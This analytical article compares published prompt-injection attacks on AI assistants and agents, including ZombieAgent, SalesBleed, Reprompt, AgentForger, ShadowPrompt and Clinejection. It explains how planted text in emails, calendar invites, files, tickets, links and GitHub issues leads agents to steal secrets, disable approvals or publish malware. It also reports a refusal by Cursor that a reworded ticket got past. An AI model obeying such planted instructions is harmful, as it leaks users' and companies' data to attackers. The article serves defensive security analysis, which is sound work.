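Radware describes the attack as needing no user action "beyond normal conversation with ChatGPT". This is a fair summary of its findings and more exact than "zero-click". OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, and Radware published its findings in January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

#### When any message will do

One variant of ZombieAgent did not require the victim to ask about email. The victim first had to share a poisoned file with ChatGPT once, which Radware counts as a one-click attack. The file caused ChatGPT to store a rule in its memory, which keeps information about the user between conversations. The rule told ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering each message from the user. From then on, a question about a recipe would have set off the attack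 as easily as a question about the inbox.

In another variant, the planted email had ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker, whose server then sent the same email to each address. This gives the attacker more victims, though each still has to ask ChatGPT about Gmail before the attack works. It suits an attacker who doesn't mind whose data he gets. It also helps him reach people in one organisation, since colleagues email each other.

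### A question about the calendar

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant on the web and on phones. In the main examples, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about her calendar, such as which events she has this week, Gemini reads the attacker's title along with the others.

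The victim only has to ask about a period that includes the attacker's event, without mentioning the event or its subject. This makes an invitation more useful to an attacker than an email, because the attacker chooses the event's date, while an email eventually drops out of requests for recent mail. People also ask assistants about their calendars in fairly predictable ways, so the attacker has little to guess.

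Some of the demonstrations needed a second action from the victim. In the one that took control of devices in the victim's home, the planted text told Gemini to open a window or switch on the boiler only after the victim replied with a common word such as "thanks". The attack would have failed against anyone who read the answer and closed the app. Thanking an assistant is as innocent as asking it a question, but not everyone does it.

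The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google had added defences by the time they presented the work that August.

### Whether an employee has to start SalesBleed

Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, an attack on Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce, on 24 September 2026. Many companies that keep customer records in Salesforce have a website form that turns each enquiry into a new record, called a lead. In the attack, a stranger fills in the form and includes instructions for the agent. The record arrives without anyone at the company having to accept or open anything.

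Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack worked "without any interaction from the victim" and that the instructions took effect when an agent later processed the record as part of normal business operations. This leaves open whether a person started the agent. If the agent handled every new lead automatically, that claim would be accurate.

According to Antipov's (2026) summary in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM"), the planted instruction stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record. The way the data got out also suggests that a person was involved. One of the three ingredients that Infosecurity Magazine lists is the agent's permission to show links or images in a user interface, which only helps the attacker if someone is using the interface. On this evidence an employee did have to ask, although both accounts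 are second-hand and a company could perhaps configure its agents differently.

If Antipov is right, the request also refers more directly to the planted text than in any of the other attacks. Marta's question about suppliers mentions no particular email, but an employee who asks an agent to process a lead is pointing it at the attacker's item. That would make SalesBleed a case of handling the planted item, unless the employee asked the agent to go through all the new leads at once. The difference matters less here than it does for email, because sales departments routinely look at the leads people submit through the company's website.

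The employee's request did not affect what the attacker could steal, unlike the question in EchoLeak. The planted text had the agent look up company names and deal sizes, and Zenity says the attacker could have requested anything the agent's tool for querying records could reach. In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts.

Zenity told Salesforce in June, and on 18 August Salesforce fixed the weakness in its filter for outside addresses that had let the data out. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this dealt with the reported flaws. Like OpenAI's restriction on web addresses before ZombieAgent, the fix blocked one way of sending data out. Such a fix can be effective, but a stranger's text still reaches the agent whenever an employee asks the same question, so the next attacker only has to find another way to get data out. Microsoft may have gone further after EchoLeak.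 Reddy and Gujral mention reports that it gave customers ways to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

### How specific the question has to be

| Attack and product | Made public | What the victim asks in the demonstration | How it has to relate to the planted text | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Questions on various office topics | By subject, but the email covers many | Fixed in May 2025 |
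| *Invitation Is All You Need*, Google Gemini | August 2025 | Which events are on her calendar | Has to cover the date of the invitation | Added defences |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | September 2025 | Research on today's emails about new employees | Has to cover the day's mail; subject untested | Fixed in early August 2025 |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search | December 2025 | "show me our budgets" | By subject | Resolved by November 2025 |
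| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT with Gmail | January 2026 | Any Gmail-related request | Has to concern Gmail | Fixed in December 2025 |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2026 | To process the record | Concerns the planted record itself | Fixed in August 2026 |

Only the variant of ZombieAgent that uses ChatGPT's memory fires on any question, and it needs a shared file first. The basic version of ZombieAgent and the calendar attack fire on any question about the account that holds the planted item, as long as the assistant reads far enough to reach it. ShadowLeak probably does too, but only if the victim uses a particular mode. EchoLeak and GeminiJack need a question on a suitable subject, though EchoLeak's long email made many subjects suitable.

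How long an attacker has to wait depends on how often someone asks a question that brings up the planted text. A victim who asks about her calendar every morning will trigger a planted invitation on the day of the event, but a planted budget document may take six months to work if the victim asks about budgets only twice a year. By then the vendor may have fixed the flaw. A company-wide document shortens the wait because any employee with access can set off the attack.

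All of these attacks also work only if the victim has connected the assistant to the targeted account and uses it to ask about what is there. An employee who has Copilot but still finds her emails with the ordinary search box is safe from EchoLeak, however many questions could trigger it. None of the disclosures estimates what share of employees do this.

### What the published success rates measure

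Radware reports a 100% success rate for both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Ravia gives no rate for EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. Levi says any employee who searched for budgets would trigger GeminiJack, but gives no count of trials. Infosecurity Magazine's report on SalesBleed gives no rate. The best-known number in *Invitation Is All You Need*, 73%, is the share of analysed threats that Nassi and colleagues rated as high or critical risk, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

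The ShadowLeak success rate comes from the last of several drafts. The first drafts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious or found it inconsistent. Later ones worked some of the time, but in some of those cases the agent contacted the attacker's server without sending the data. Radware then found a version that worked every time in repeated tests. An attacker could do the same work in advance on his own ChatGPT account, so it is fair to judge the attack by its best version. But the rate applies only to that version and to the model as it stood that summer.

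Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran. If an attack works in all *n* of *n* independent trials, the lowest true rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

This gives 74% for ten trials, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. Any of these rates would make the attack very effective, so the missing number of trials doesn't change much. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, also reproduced ZombieAgent, independently confirming that the attack worked, though not that it always did. Radware was using the same pages to advertise a product against such attacks.

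The conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs. In ShadowLeak's demonstration, the mailbox held both the attacker's email and a genuine email with personal data to steal, and the user asked for research on that day's mail with web access switched on. The agent was almost certain to read the planted text. The 100% is therefore a conditional success rate, the share of runs in which an attack succeeds once the agent has read the planted text. A company can learn from it what would happen to an employee who made that request on that day.

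Suppose Marta used Deep Research on her mail on two of the 20 working days in a month, and each time asked only about that day's messages. An attacker who sent her one ShadowLeak email on a random working day would have had a one in ten chance of choosing one of those two days. He could have improved his odds by emailing her every day, but he would have been more likely to be noticed. ZombieAgent's broader trigger would have given each email more chances to work, since a message that arrived on Monday could still be in her inbox when she asked about her mail on Thursday.

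## Attacks that need the victim to open a file, assign a task or follow a link

An attacker can try to get the victim to give his instructions to the assistant, rather than wait for her to ask the right question. She might upload his file, assign his support request to her coding agent, or click a link that starts the assistant with his instructions. The assistant is then almost certain to receive them, so the attacker's main problem is getting her to take that step.

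### A file that the victim uploads to ChatGPT

In August 2025 Zenity published an attack on Connectors, the ChatGPT feature that lets it search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Zenity put "0click" in the title and wrote that the data leaves without the user "ever clicking on a single thing".

Zenity's attack on ChatGPT starts with a document that contains instructions in tiny white type. The victim uploads it and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches her Google Drive for API keys, which programs use like passwords to access online services, and puts them in the address of an image. Her browser sends the keys to the attacker when it fetches the image. The first attempt failed because ChatGPT checks an image's address before displaying it, but a second worked with an image on a host that the check accepted. The victim did the same things in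 both attempts.

Zenity describes the victim's part more exactly at the end of its account, where it says that she only has to upload a file from an untrusted source and that the attack requires no additional clicks after that. Its count of zero therefore leaves out the few clicks she needs to upload the attacker's file to ChatGPT.

In Zenity's own account of its demonstration, the victim uploads the attacker's document to ChatGPT, and nothing happens until she does. But according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, Zenity showed that an attacker could compromise users "simply by having a document shared with them". Sharing might work by another route, since ChatGPT can search a connected Drive and might find a stranger's document there when the victim asks about its subject. That would resemble GeminiJack, in which an employee's search brought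 up a shared document. Zenity doesn't report trying it, and the victim would still have to ask a question.

Zenity calls uploading such a file "something we all do on a daily basis", but gives no figures. People often ask assistants for summaries, and a long document is a natural candidate. Zenity points out that a malicious colleague could exploit this by sending everyone long, trustworthy-looking files or by adding instructions to documents the firm already has. An outsider has a harder task, because he has to send Marta a document that she thinks is worth knowing about but doesn't want to read herself, such as a supplier's 40-page terms of business.

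Marta's caution might help her, because she can see that the file comes from a stranger. But staff usually learn to distrust attachments because opening one can infect a computer, so she could easily think that asking an assistant for a summary is safer than opening the file.

In a companion post, Zenity describes three more attacks on ChatGPT that start the same way. In its example, colleagues ask the victim to review a job candidate's CV, and she uploads it and asks for a summary. Zenity labels two of the attacks "0click". In the third, she has to click a link in ChatGPT's answer, click again to authorise something on a page with a strange address, and type her email address and password into a fake login page. Zenity admits that a cautious user might notice something wrong.

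The other two attacks, which Zenity does label "0click", need no further action from the user after the request for a summary. One steals ChatGPT's stored memories of the user, and the other steals the current conversation. Zenity uses the label because the user no longer has to take the later steps, much as Ravia's group did when it replaced EchoLeak's link and invitation with an image that loaded by itself.

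The conversation attack also depends on what the victim typed before she uploaded the file. In the demonstration, she had already told ChatGPT secrets in the same chat. Someone who starts a new chat for each document would reveal little more than her request for a summary.

### A ticket that the developer hands to Cursor

Another attack in the same series targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can connect Cursor to Jira, where teams record each piece of work as a ticket. Zenity points out that many companies automatically copy requests from their customer support system into Jira. An outsider can then email the support address, and the email becomes a ticket among the developers' other work without anyone at the company having to accept it.

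Zenity summarises this as a "0click attack through a malicious Jira ticket", which leaves out the developer's role. In the test, Zenity's researcher asked Cursor for help with the ticket. Cursor refused at first because the ticket contained a request for secrets, but after the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found an access token in the project's code and sent it out.

In a second test, the ticket led Cursor to login details for Amazon's cloud service, which the researcher had stored elsewhere on the computer. The attack worked after several attempts, even though a Cursor setting for protecting files outside the project was on.

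The developer also had to have turned on Cursor's auto-run mode beforehand, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time. Zenity considers this mode common because approving every step is exhausting. The researcher used it in the first test. Zenity's account of the second test is inconsistent: it first says that auto-run was on, then that the researcher had turned it off out of caution. In that test, Cursor was ready to send the login details but would have needed permission. Only the first test therefore shows a theft that needed nothing from the developer after her request.

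Asking for help with a particular ticket is an ordinary part of a developer's job, and the ticket is in her company's own system, so she has less reason to be suspicious than Marta has with a stranger's attachment. She might also ask Cursor to summarise all her open tickets, which Zenity mentions as a normal use but did not demonstrate in an attack. The attack would then depend on an ordinary question that covers the poisoned ticket along with the others.

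If a company's support staff sort customers' messages and pass only real faults on to developers, the attacker's ticket has to look like a real fault to the support staff too. The ticket in Zenity's second test was disguised as a request for troubleshooting help and contained a block of encoded text. This text might puzzle a support worker, or she might take it for technical detail that developers want.

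Zenity reported the attack to Cursor in June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that this was a known issue. It advised users to review each server before connecting it to the agent and to use only servers that access trusted content. This advice is hard to apply to Jira, because a developer may reasonably trust her company's own ticket system without knowing that it also copies in messages from the public.

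### Links that ask the question for her

Some AI services accept a prompt in a web address, so people can share or save a link that opens the assistant with a question already in the box. If the service also submits the question automatically, whoever wrote the link decides what the victim's assistant is asked to do.

A prompt in a link reaches the model as the user's own request, whereas a poisoned email arrives as outside content and works only if the model treats it as a command. The link attack also doesn't depend on retrieval, because the click delivers the attacker's text directly. The attacker still has to get around any safeguards the service applies to its users' requests.

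#### Reprompt

Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, found a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, and named it Reprompt. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address while signed in, and Copilot carries out the prompt in the link. The victim doesn't have to type anything or have connected any other accounts.

The link's prompt told Copilot to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new question on Copilot's last answer. In the demonstration, the server requested the user's name and location and a summary of her last conversation. Varonis says closing the Copilot tab did not stop the attack. It calls the attack "single-click", and the victim does not have to do anything else. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published it in January 2026, and the business version of Copilot was not affected.

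#### SearchLeak

The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, had a similar flaw. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, June 2026) described a link that opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's instructions as the search. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image, and one of Microsoft's own services passed the request on to the attacker. The victim might have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an odd answer.

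An attacker using EchoLeak depended on the victim asking a question that brought valuable information into Copilot's context. With SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the search and could have asked directly for the firm's bank details. Varonis demonstrated only the theft of an email's title, but its example title contained a security code. Such codes usually expire within minutes, so the victim would have to click the link while the code was still valid.

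Varonis calls SearchLeak "one-click" and stresses that there is "no second click". Microsoft assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and its highest severity rating, critical. The CVSS scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The gap would be exactly this size if Microsoft had counted the click as user interaction and the NVD had not, but also if they had disagreed about whether the attacker needs an account. The totals alone therefore don't show how each scorer treated the click.

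Varonis advises users to inspect links before clicking, especially long links to Microsoft 365 that contain encoded text. The advice is reasonable but hard to follow, because employees have probably learned to check whether a link leads to the site it claims to, and this one does. The Next Web reports that phishing filters that screen links were also unlikely to catch it, for the same reason.

#### CometJacking

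Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can use the owner's email and calendar. The browser security company LayerX found that a link could give the assistant a prompt and direct it to use its stored memory of the owner's past activity. In one test, a link made the assistant copy all the messages in a connected email account and send them to LayerX's server. In another, it did the same with calendar invitations.

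LayerX writes that the attack needs a single malicious link, which a user can click or a website can redirect her to without her noticing. In the second case, she only has to visit the page that redirects her. The attack can steal emails and invitations only if she has connected those accounts, and the assistant's memory holds only what she has already used it for, so the attack could have taken little from someone who had just installed Comet.

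LayerX reported the flaw in August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". LayerX mentions no later fix.

#### AgentForger

A click can also set up an attack that needs nothing more from the victim. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents feature lets users build agents that work in a company's email, calendar and chat programs and can run on a schedule. Normally, a user describes the agent, connects accounts, decides which actions need her approval, then tests and publishes it. Zenity Labs found that a link could start this process with the attacker's description, and that the agent builder then completed every step itself.

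In the demonstration, the new agent used accounts that the victim had connected to ChatGPT earlier, so no request for access appeared. The builder followed an instruction to turn off approvals for her email and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked her inbox for messages from the attacker. After one click, the attacker could therefore email new instructions at any time, and the agent would carry them out without further action from her.

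The victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one account. These conditions are normal in a company that uses the feature. The researchers write that the process ran "without user interaction, except for the victim clicking the link". Zenity reported the attack to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw four days later by removing the part of the link that carried the prompt. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) announced the attack in July.

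Zenity also showed that a forged agent could send phishing messages to colleagues and so create more forged agents. An employee might be wary of a ChatGPT link from a stranger, but the second round of links would come from a coworker's real account.

### A page that the victim only has to load

In March 2026, Koi Security, a company that checks browser extensions and other software, published a flaw it named ShadowPrompt in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension puts the Claude assistant in a side panel, from which it can read and operate websites for the user. Koi wrote that there were "No clicks, no permission prompts", and that the victim would "Just visit a page".

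The extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of Anthropic's claude.ai. One subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA, and an old version of it let outsiders run their own code. An attacker could load that version invisibly in their own page and use it to send the extension a prompt, which the extension treated as the user's. Koi demonstrated that the attack could steal a token that gives lasting access to a Google account.

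ShadowPrompt required the victim to have the extension installed, as more than three million people did, and to open the attacker's page. She did not have to ask Claude anything. If she reached the page by clicking a link, that was the same click as in Reprompt. The Hacker News (2026) and other outlets described ShadowPrompt as a zero-click flaw, although in the older usage for phones, an attack that begins when the target opens a link is one-click.

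The two labels come closer to agreeing if the victim reaches the page without prompting from the attacker. Koi says any website could have exploited the flaw, so an attacker might have broken into a site that people already visit. The attacker would have had less control over who came, but would not have needed to persuade anyone to visit. Under CVSS 4.0, this would be Passive interaction.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and released a corrected extension on 15 January. The supplier of the old software fixed its part in February, which protected people who had not yet updated.

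### How these actions compare with falling for phishing

| Attack | What the victim does | How usual that is at work | What she must have set up already | What the discloser calls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer on ChatGPT Connectors | Uploads the attacker's file and asks for a summary | Common, though less so with a stranger's file | A connected Google Drive | "0click" |
| Cursor and Jira | Asks Cursor for help with the attacker's ticket | Routine for a developer | A connection to Jira, with auto-run on | "0click" |
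| Reprompt | Clicks a link to Microsoft's site | Routine, but the link arrives unasked | A signed-in Copilot Personal account | Single-click |
| SearchLeak | Clicks a link to Microsoft's site | Routine, but the link arrives unasked | A Copilot Enterprise account | One-click |
| CometJacking | Clicks a link or visits a page that redirects her | Routine, but the link arrives unasked | The Comet browser, with some history or connected accounts | A single malicious link |
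| AgentForger | Clicks a link to ChatGPT | Routine, but the link arrives unasked | Workspace Agents and one connected account | One click |
| ShadowPrompt | Loads the attacker's page | Constant for any page, rarer for this one | The Claude extension | "No clicks" |

None of the disclosures estimates how many people would take the necessary step, and records of real attacks don't provide an estimate either. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of anyone exploiting SearchLeak, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* mentions none for AgentForger. For attacks that use a link, the closest evidence comes from companies and universities that send their own staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks.

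*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails that a large American research university sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked the link in 12.47% of cases. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers a smaller and more recent set of more than 13,000 emails from 2024. Before any training, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate later fell as low as 2.8% and was 4.2% in the last quarter. On these figures, a link sent to one person works between one time in 36 and one time in eight.

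The university's figures also show why a one-click attack on an assistant is more effective than an ordinary phishing link. Many phishing emails lead to a fake login page, where the attacker gets nothing until the victim types her password. In the campaigns that recorded this step, employees gave away their login details in 2.99% of cases. That is about a quarter of the overall click rate, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of emails. With SearchLeak or AgentForger, the click alone was enough, so anyone who clicked but would have stopped at a login page also became a victim.

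It's hard to say whether people would click on these links more or less often than on the test emails. The links lead to microsoft.com or chatgpt.com, so someone who checks the address finds nothing wrong. Filters catch some ordinary phishing but are unlikely to stop these links. Organisations usually let their own test emails through, so the measured click rates don't account for emails that filters would block. However, a click achieves nothing if the recipient doesn't use the product. If only half the staff had Copilot Enterprise, a 12% click rate would give the attacker at most 6%.

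An attacker who will accept anyone's data can make up for low rates by writing to more people. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 4.2% rate from the end of 2024, the chance of at least one click is 58% for 20 recipients and 99% for 100. These figures assume that recipients act independently, but a colleague who spots the trick may warn the rest. In the university's campaigns, employees reported 5.62% of the emails as suspicious, so a message to 100 people would produce about six reports on average. The attacker would probably get a click, but the security team might hear about the attack soon afterwards.

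Sending more emails to the same person works less well than the formula suggests. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next one they received 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. An attacker who wants data from one careful person may therefore fail many times, while someone else in the same office might click on the second or third email. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* found that 35.5% of employees fell for at least one email during the year.

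Click rates are less useful for estimating how often victims would do what the file and ticket attacks require. Phishing tests measure how often people respond to an unexpected message, but a developer who asks for help with a ticket is doing her job, and she might ask for help with most of her tickets. The chance that she does so with the attacker's ticket could be far higher than 12%. For the uploaded file it could be much lower, since Marta would have to open the message, want to know what the document says and choose to ask ChatGPT about it.

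## Attacks on agents that start without anyone asking

Suppose Marta's firm sets up a second agent, which reads every email sent to the orders address, looks up the customer and forwards the message to the right colleague. The agent starts when an email arrives, so a stranger who writes to that address doesn't need Marta to ask a question, upload a file, click a link or be at her desk.

### What starts the agent

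An agent's trigger is the event that starts it, commonly an incoming email, a new record such as a support case or a completed web form, a new issue in a code repository, or a scheduled time. Whoever built the agent chose the trigger, perhaps months before the attack, and nobody has to do anything when it fires. That choice applied to all messages, not specifically to the attacker's. The right value for user interaction is therefore None under either version of CVSS. The dispute over whether a victim's ordinary question to an assistant counts as interaction doesn't arise here.

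The same kind of planted item can start one agent automatically but affect another only after an employee asks a question. The Decoder describes a Zenity attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant in which the attacker created support cases and waited for a sales representative to ask something like "What are my latest cases?" Einstein then changed the customers' email addresses so that later messages would go through the attacker's domain. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025. If a company had set an agent to process each case on arrival, the same planted text would have worked without a question. The poisoned lead in SalesBleed and the poisoned Jira ticket also entered the company's systems without an employee's help, but the ticket, and apparently the lead, took effect only after an employee acted.

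When an email or an issue triggers the agent, the attacker decides when it runs. He can send the email or open the issue at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is likely to notice what the agent does. If the agent runs on a schedule, he has to wait for the next run, which took at most five minutes for the agent that AgentForger created. If an agent runs once a night, an email sent at a random time waits 12 hours on average. That is still far better for the attacker than planting a document about budgets and hoping someone asks about them.

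The attacker can also try again whenever he likes. If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten emails. The same ten emails to an assistant that waits for questions might produce no attempts at all. The 89% figure is probably too high if he keeps sending the same text to the same model, but he can change the wording each time. Some agents reply to him, and he can use the replies to decide what to change.

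### A customer-service agent that emailed its records to a stranger

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. The agent watched an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed them the details. Zenity built a simplified copy to attack. The copy started whenever a new email arrived. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email.

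Zenity's researchers, playing the attacker, first emailed the agent to find out what it had, and it replied with the name of its file. A similar email got it to list its tools, including some of Copilot Studio's internal ones. The researchers could then refer to the file and the Salesforce tool by name in their next messages.

Zenity's second article describes the data theft. One email made the agent reply within a few seconds with the whole file, which had about ten rows. Another made it fetch customer records and send as many as would fit in a message. Zenity writes that this happened with "0 human interaction", which is accurate here because no employee had to do anything for the attack to work.

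Each step of the attack was part of the agent's normal job. It had to accept mail from strangers because customers write from outside, read Salesforce to understand their requests, and send email to pass them on. The agent could email the data directly to the attacker, who needed no image or link to get it out.

Zenity attacked its own copy, so it obtained none of McKinsey's records, and the original may have had safeguards that the copy lacked. Zenity gives no success rate. Still, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the findings "sobering reading" for organisations considering such agents, although its writer admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports.

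Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it was mainly a classifier that recognises planted instructions and keeps them from the agent. The original emails stopped working. Zenity expects that other wordings would get through, which is plausible, since Ravia's group got EchoLeak past a similar classifier. Such a filter makes each attempt less likely to work but does not limit how many attempts an attacker can make.

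### Agents that read every new issue in a code repository

Anyone with an account on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, can open an issue in a public project to report a bug or request a feature. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can run a program each time that happens. Some projects use it to start an AI agent that triages new issues by labelling, summarising or answering them. A pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, can start an agent in the same way.

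*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's post for the security company Aikido, describes the triage agent in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line AI tool. The automation copied the title and text of an issue straight into the agent's prompt, so opening an issue both started the agent and gave it the attacker's text. The agent did not have to search for that text. It had access to several secret keys and could edit issues.

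In Aikido's test, planted text got the agent to write its keys into the issue. On a public repository, the attacker or anyone else could have read them by reloading the page. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

Daelman also explains which settings make other agents vulnerable:

- Anthropic's Claude Code action by default runs only for people with permission to change the project's code. A project can switch this restriction off, and Daelman writes that an attacker who can start such an agent can almost always get a powerful GitHub access token.
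- OpenAI's Codex action has the same restriction and a second safeguard, which limits what the agent can do on the machine. The project must have weakened both.
- GitHub's AI Inference becomes dangerous if the project has given it access to GitHub's own tools, which it can then use with the project's privileges.

A project that leaves Claude Code or Codex on its default settings is therefore safe from an attack planted in a stranger's issue unless someone with permission starts the agent on that issue.

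#### Cline

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added a Claude-based agent to triage issues. According to Willison (2026), the agent ran whenever any user opened an issue, could execute commands and write files, and received the issue's title in its prompt. If the default restriction that Daelman describes applied at the time, someone at Cline must have switched it off.

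*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that an attacker who took over Cline's issue triage agent could have released malware to Cline's users, who number in the millions according to Khan. The agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automation that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could have planted files there and reached the publishing credentials. Anyone with a GitHub account could have started this attack at any time in the 50 days before 9 February 2026. Cline has since removed the agent.

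On 17 February someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes it to the same flaw and reports that it installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated during that time. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the publishing token. The flaw was closed eight days before the release, so if the thief did use the triage agent, he did so before then.

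The case also shows that "the victim" can mean two groups. Cline's maintainers had to do nothing for the agent to run. The developers who ended up with unwanted software had to install an update, though many people do that routinely and some programs do it automatically.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports a later attack by the security engineer Aonan Guan, with two Johns Hopkins researchers. It hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through comments and similar content. Because the attack worked on agents from three companies, the weakness seems to come more from combining public text with a privileged agent than from any one company's model.

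### Sixty-three real email agents

Demonstrations like Zenity's cover one agent at a time. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested 63 email applications that use LLMs. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and kept the ones that connected to a test mailbox and completed an email task. The attacker in their study knows the victim's address and can only send email.

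The planted text imitates technical notices from a mail system, so that the attacker's action looks like a repair the agent must make before it can continue. The attack succeeded in 73.54% of 480 controlled trials, which covered six models and four software frameworks for building agents. Four simpler attacks, which tell the agent more directly to follow new orders, succeeded 4.58% to 8.13% of the time.

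The researchers then attacked the 63 applications, trying to get a sensitive email out of the test mailbox. They tested all of them on Gmail with each of the six models (378 combinations) and the compatible ones on ten mail services with GPT-5.2 (492 combinations). They report a total of 870, but the 63 combinations of Gmail with GPT-5.2 seem to appear in both sets, which would leave 807 different ones. The attacks eventually succeeded against every combination, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the first set and 1.89 in the second.

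The average number of attempts needed ranged from 1.41 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If every attempt on a model had the same chance of working, those averages would imply success rates of about 71% and 42% per email. At 42%, at least one of five emails would work 93% of the time. Sending several emails would help an attacker a lot against an agent that reads each message on arrival, but an assistant that waits for its owner would have to be asked about the attacker's emails more than once.

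The study doesn't establish how many of the 63 applications belong to the first group. Wu and colleagues classify 57 of them (90.48%) as fully automated, meaning that the application can carry out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one. An application that does nothing until its owner types "summarize my latest emails", one of the researchers' examples of a user's instruction, could still qualify. In one of their tests, the user asks the agent to read the latest email. The test program generally sends the attacker's email and allows five minutes for processing, which would work whether the agent starts by itself or the program starts it.

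The other six applications require confirmation for sensitive operations. It's hard to see how all 63 could have leaked an email to the attacker unless the testers approved the requests in those six, or counted attacks as successful even when no email was sent. The perfect score is therefore best taken as a result about agents that can act without confirmation.

Wu and colleagues contacted 67 vendors, 22 of which acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which the researchers withheld because the flaws were still open at publication.

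### Agents that decide for themselves when to help

Some personal assistants have no fixed trigger. They watch what their user is doing and offer help when they judge it useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied whether a seller could make such an assistant promote his product. The seller knows nothing about the user and controls only his own product's description. He plants instructions in it for the assistant to keep recommending the product, connect it with whatever the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step.

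The experiments used three simulated environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models taking turns as the user. Each combination covered 144 tasks, such as choosing software or a trip, with three candidates per task. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's product. The table gives averages over the six user models.

| Environment | How the assistant comes to offer help | Chose the product, no planted text | Chose the product, planted text |
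|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Follows the user's activity in simulated apps and can read her notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | A separate step decides from her activity whether to start the assistant | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Makes suggestions from its memory of earlier interactions | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Only TGL has a distinct step at which the assistant might never start, and its percentages include the episodes in which the assistant didn't start. That step hardly hindered the attack. With GPT-5 as the user and no planted text, the assistant recommended the seller's product in 49.3% of episodes and a rival in 50.7%, so it must have started every time. But each episode was built around a decision the user had delegated to the assistant, so the experiment can't show how often such an assistant would start on an ordinary day, or whether it would then look at the seller's text.

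The user also has to accept the recommendation, and the planted text worked largely by making it more persuasive. In PARE, with GPT-5 playing the user, the user chose the product in 43.8% of episodes when the assistant was told to favour it, and in 79.9% when the assistant was also told to draw on the user's own notes. Models playing users may be easier or harder to persuade than people, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real buyers. Their agents choose what to propose, whereas Zenity's agent could finish the theft before anyone saw a proposal.

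### How common self-starting agents are

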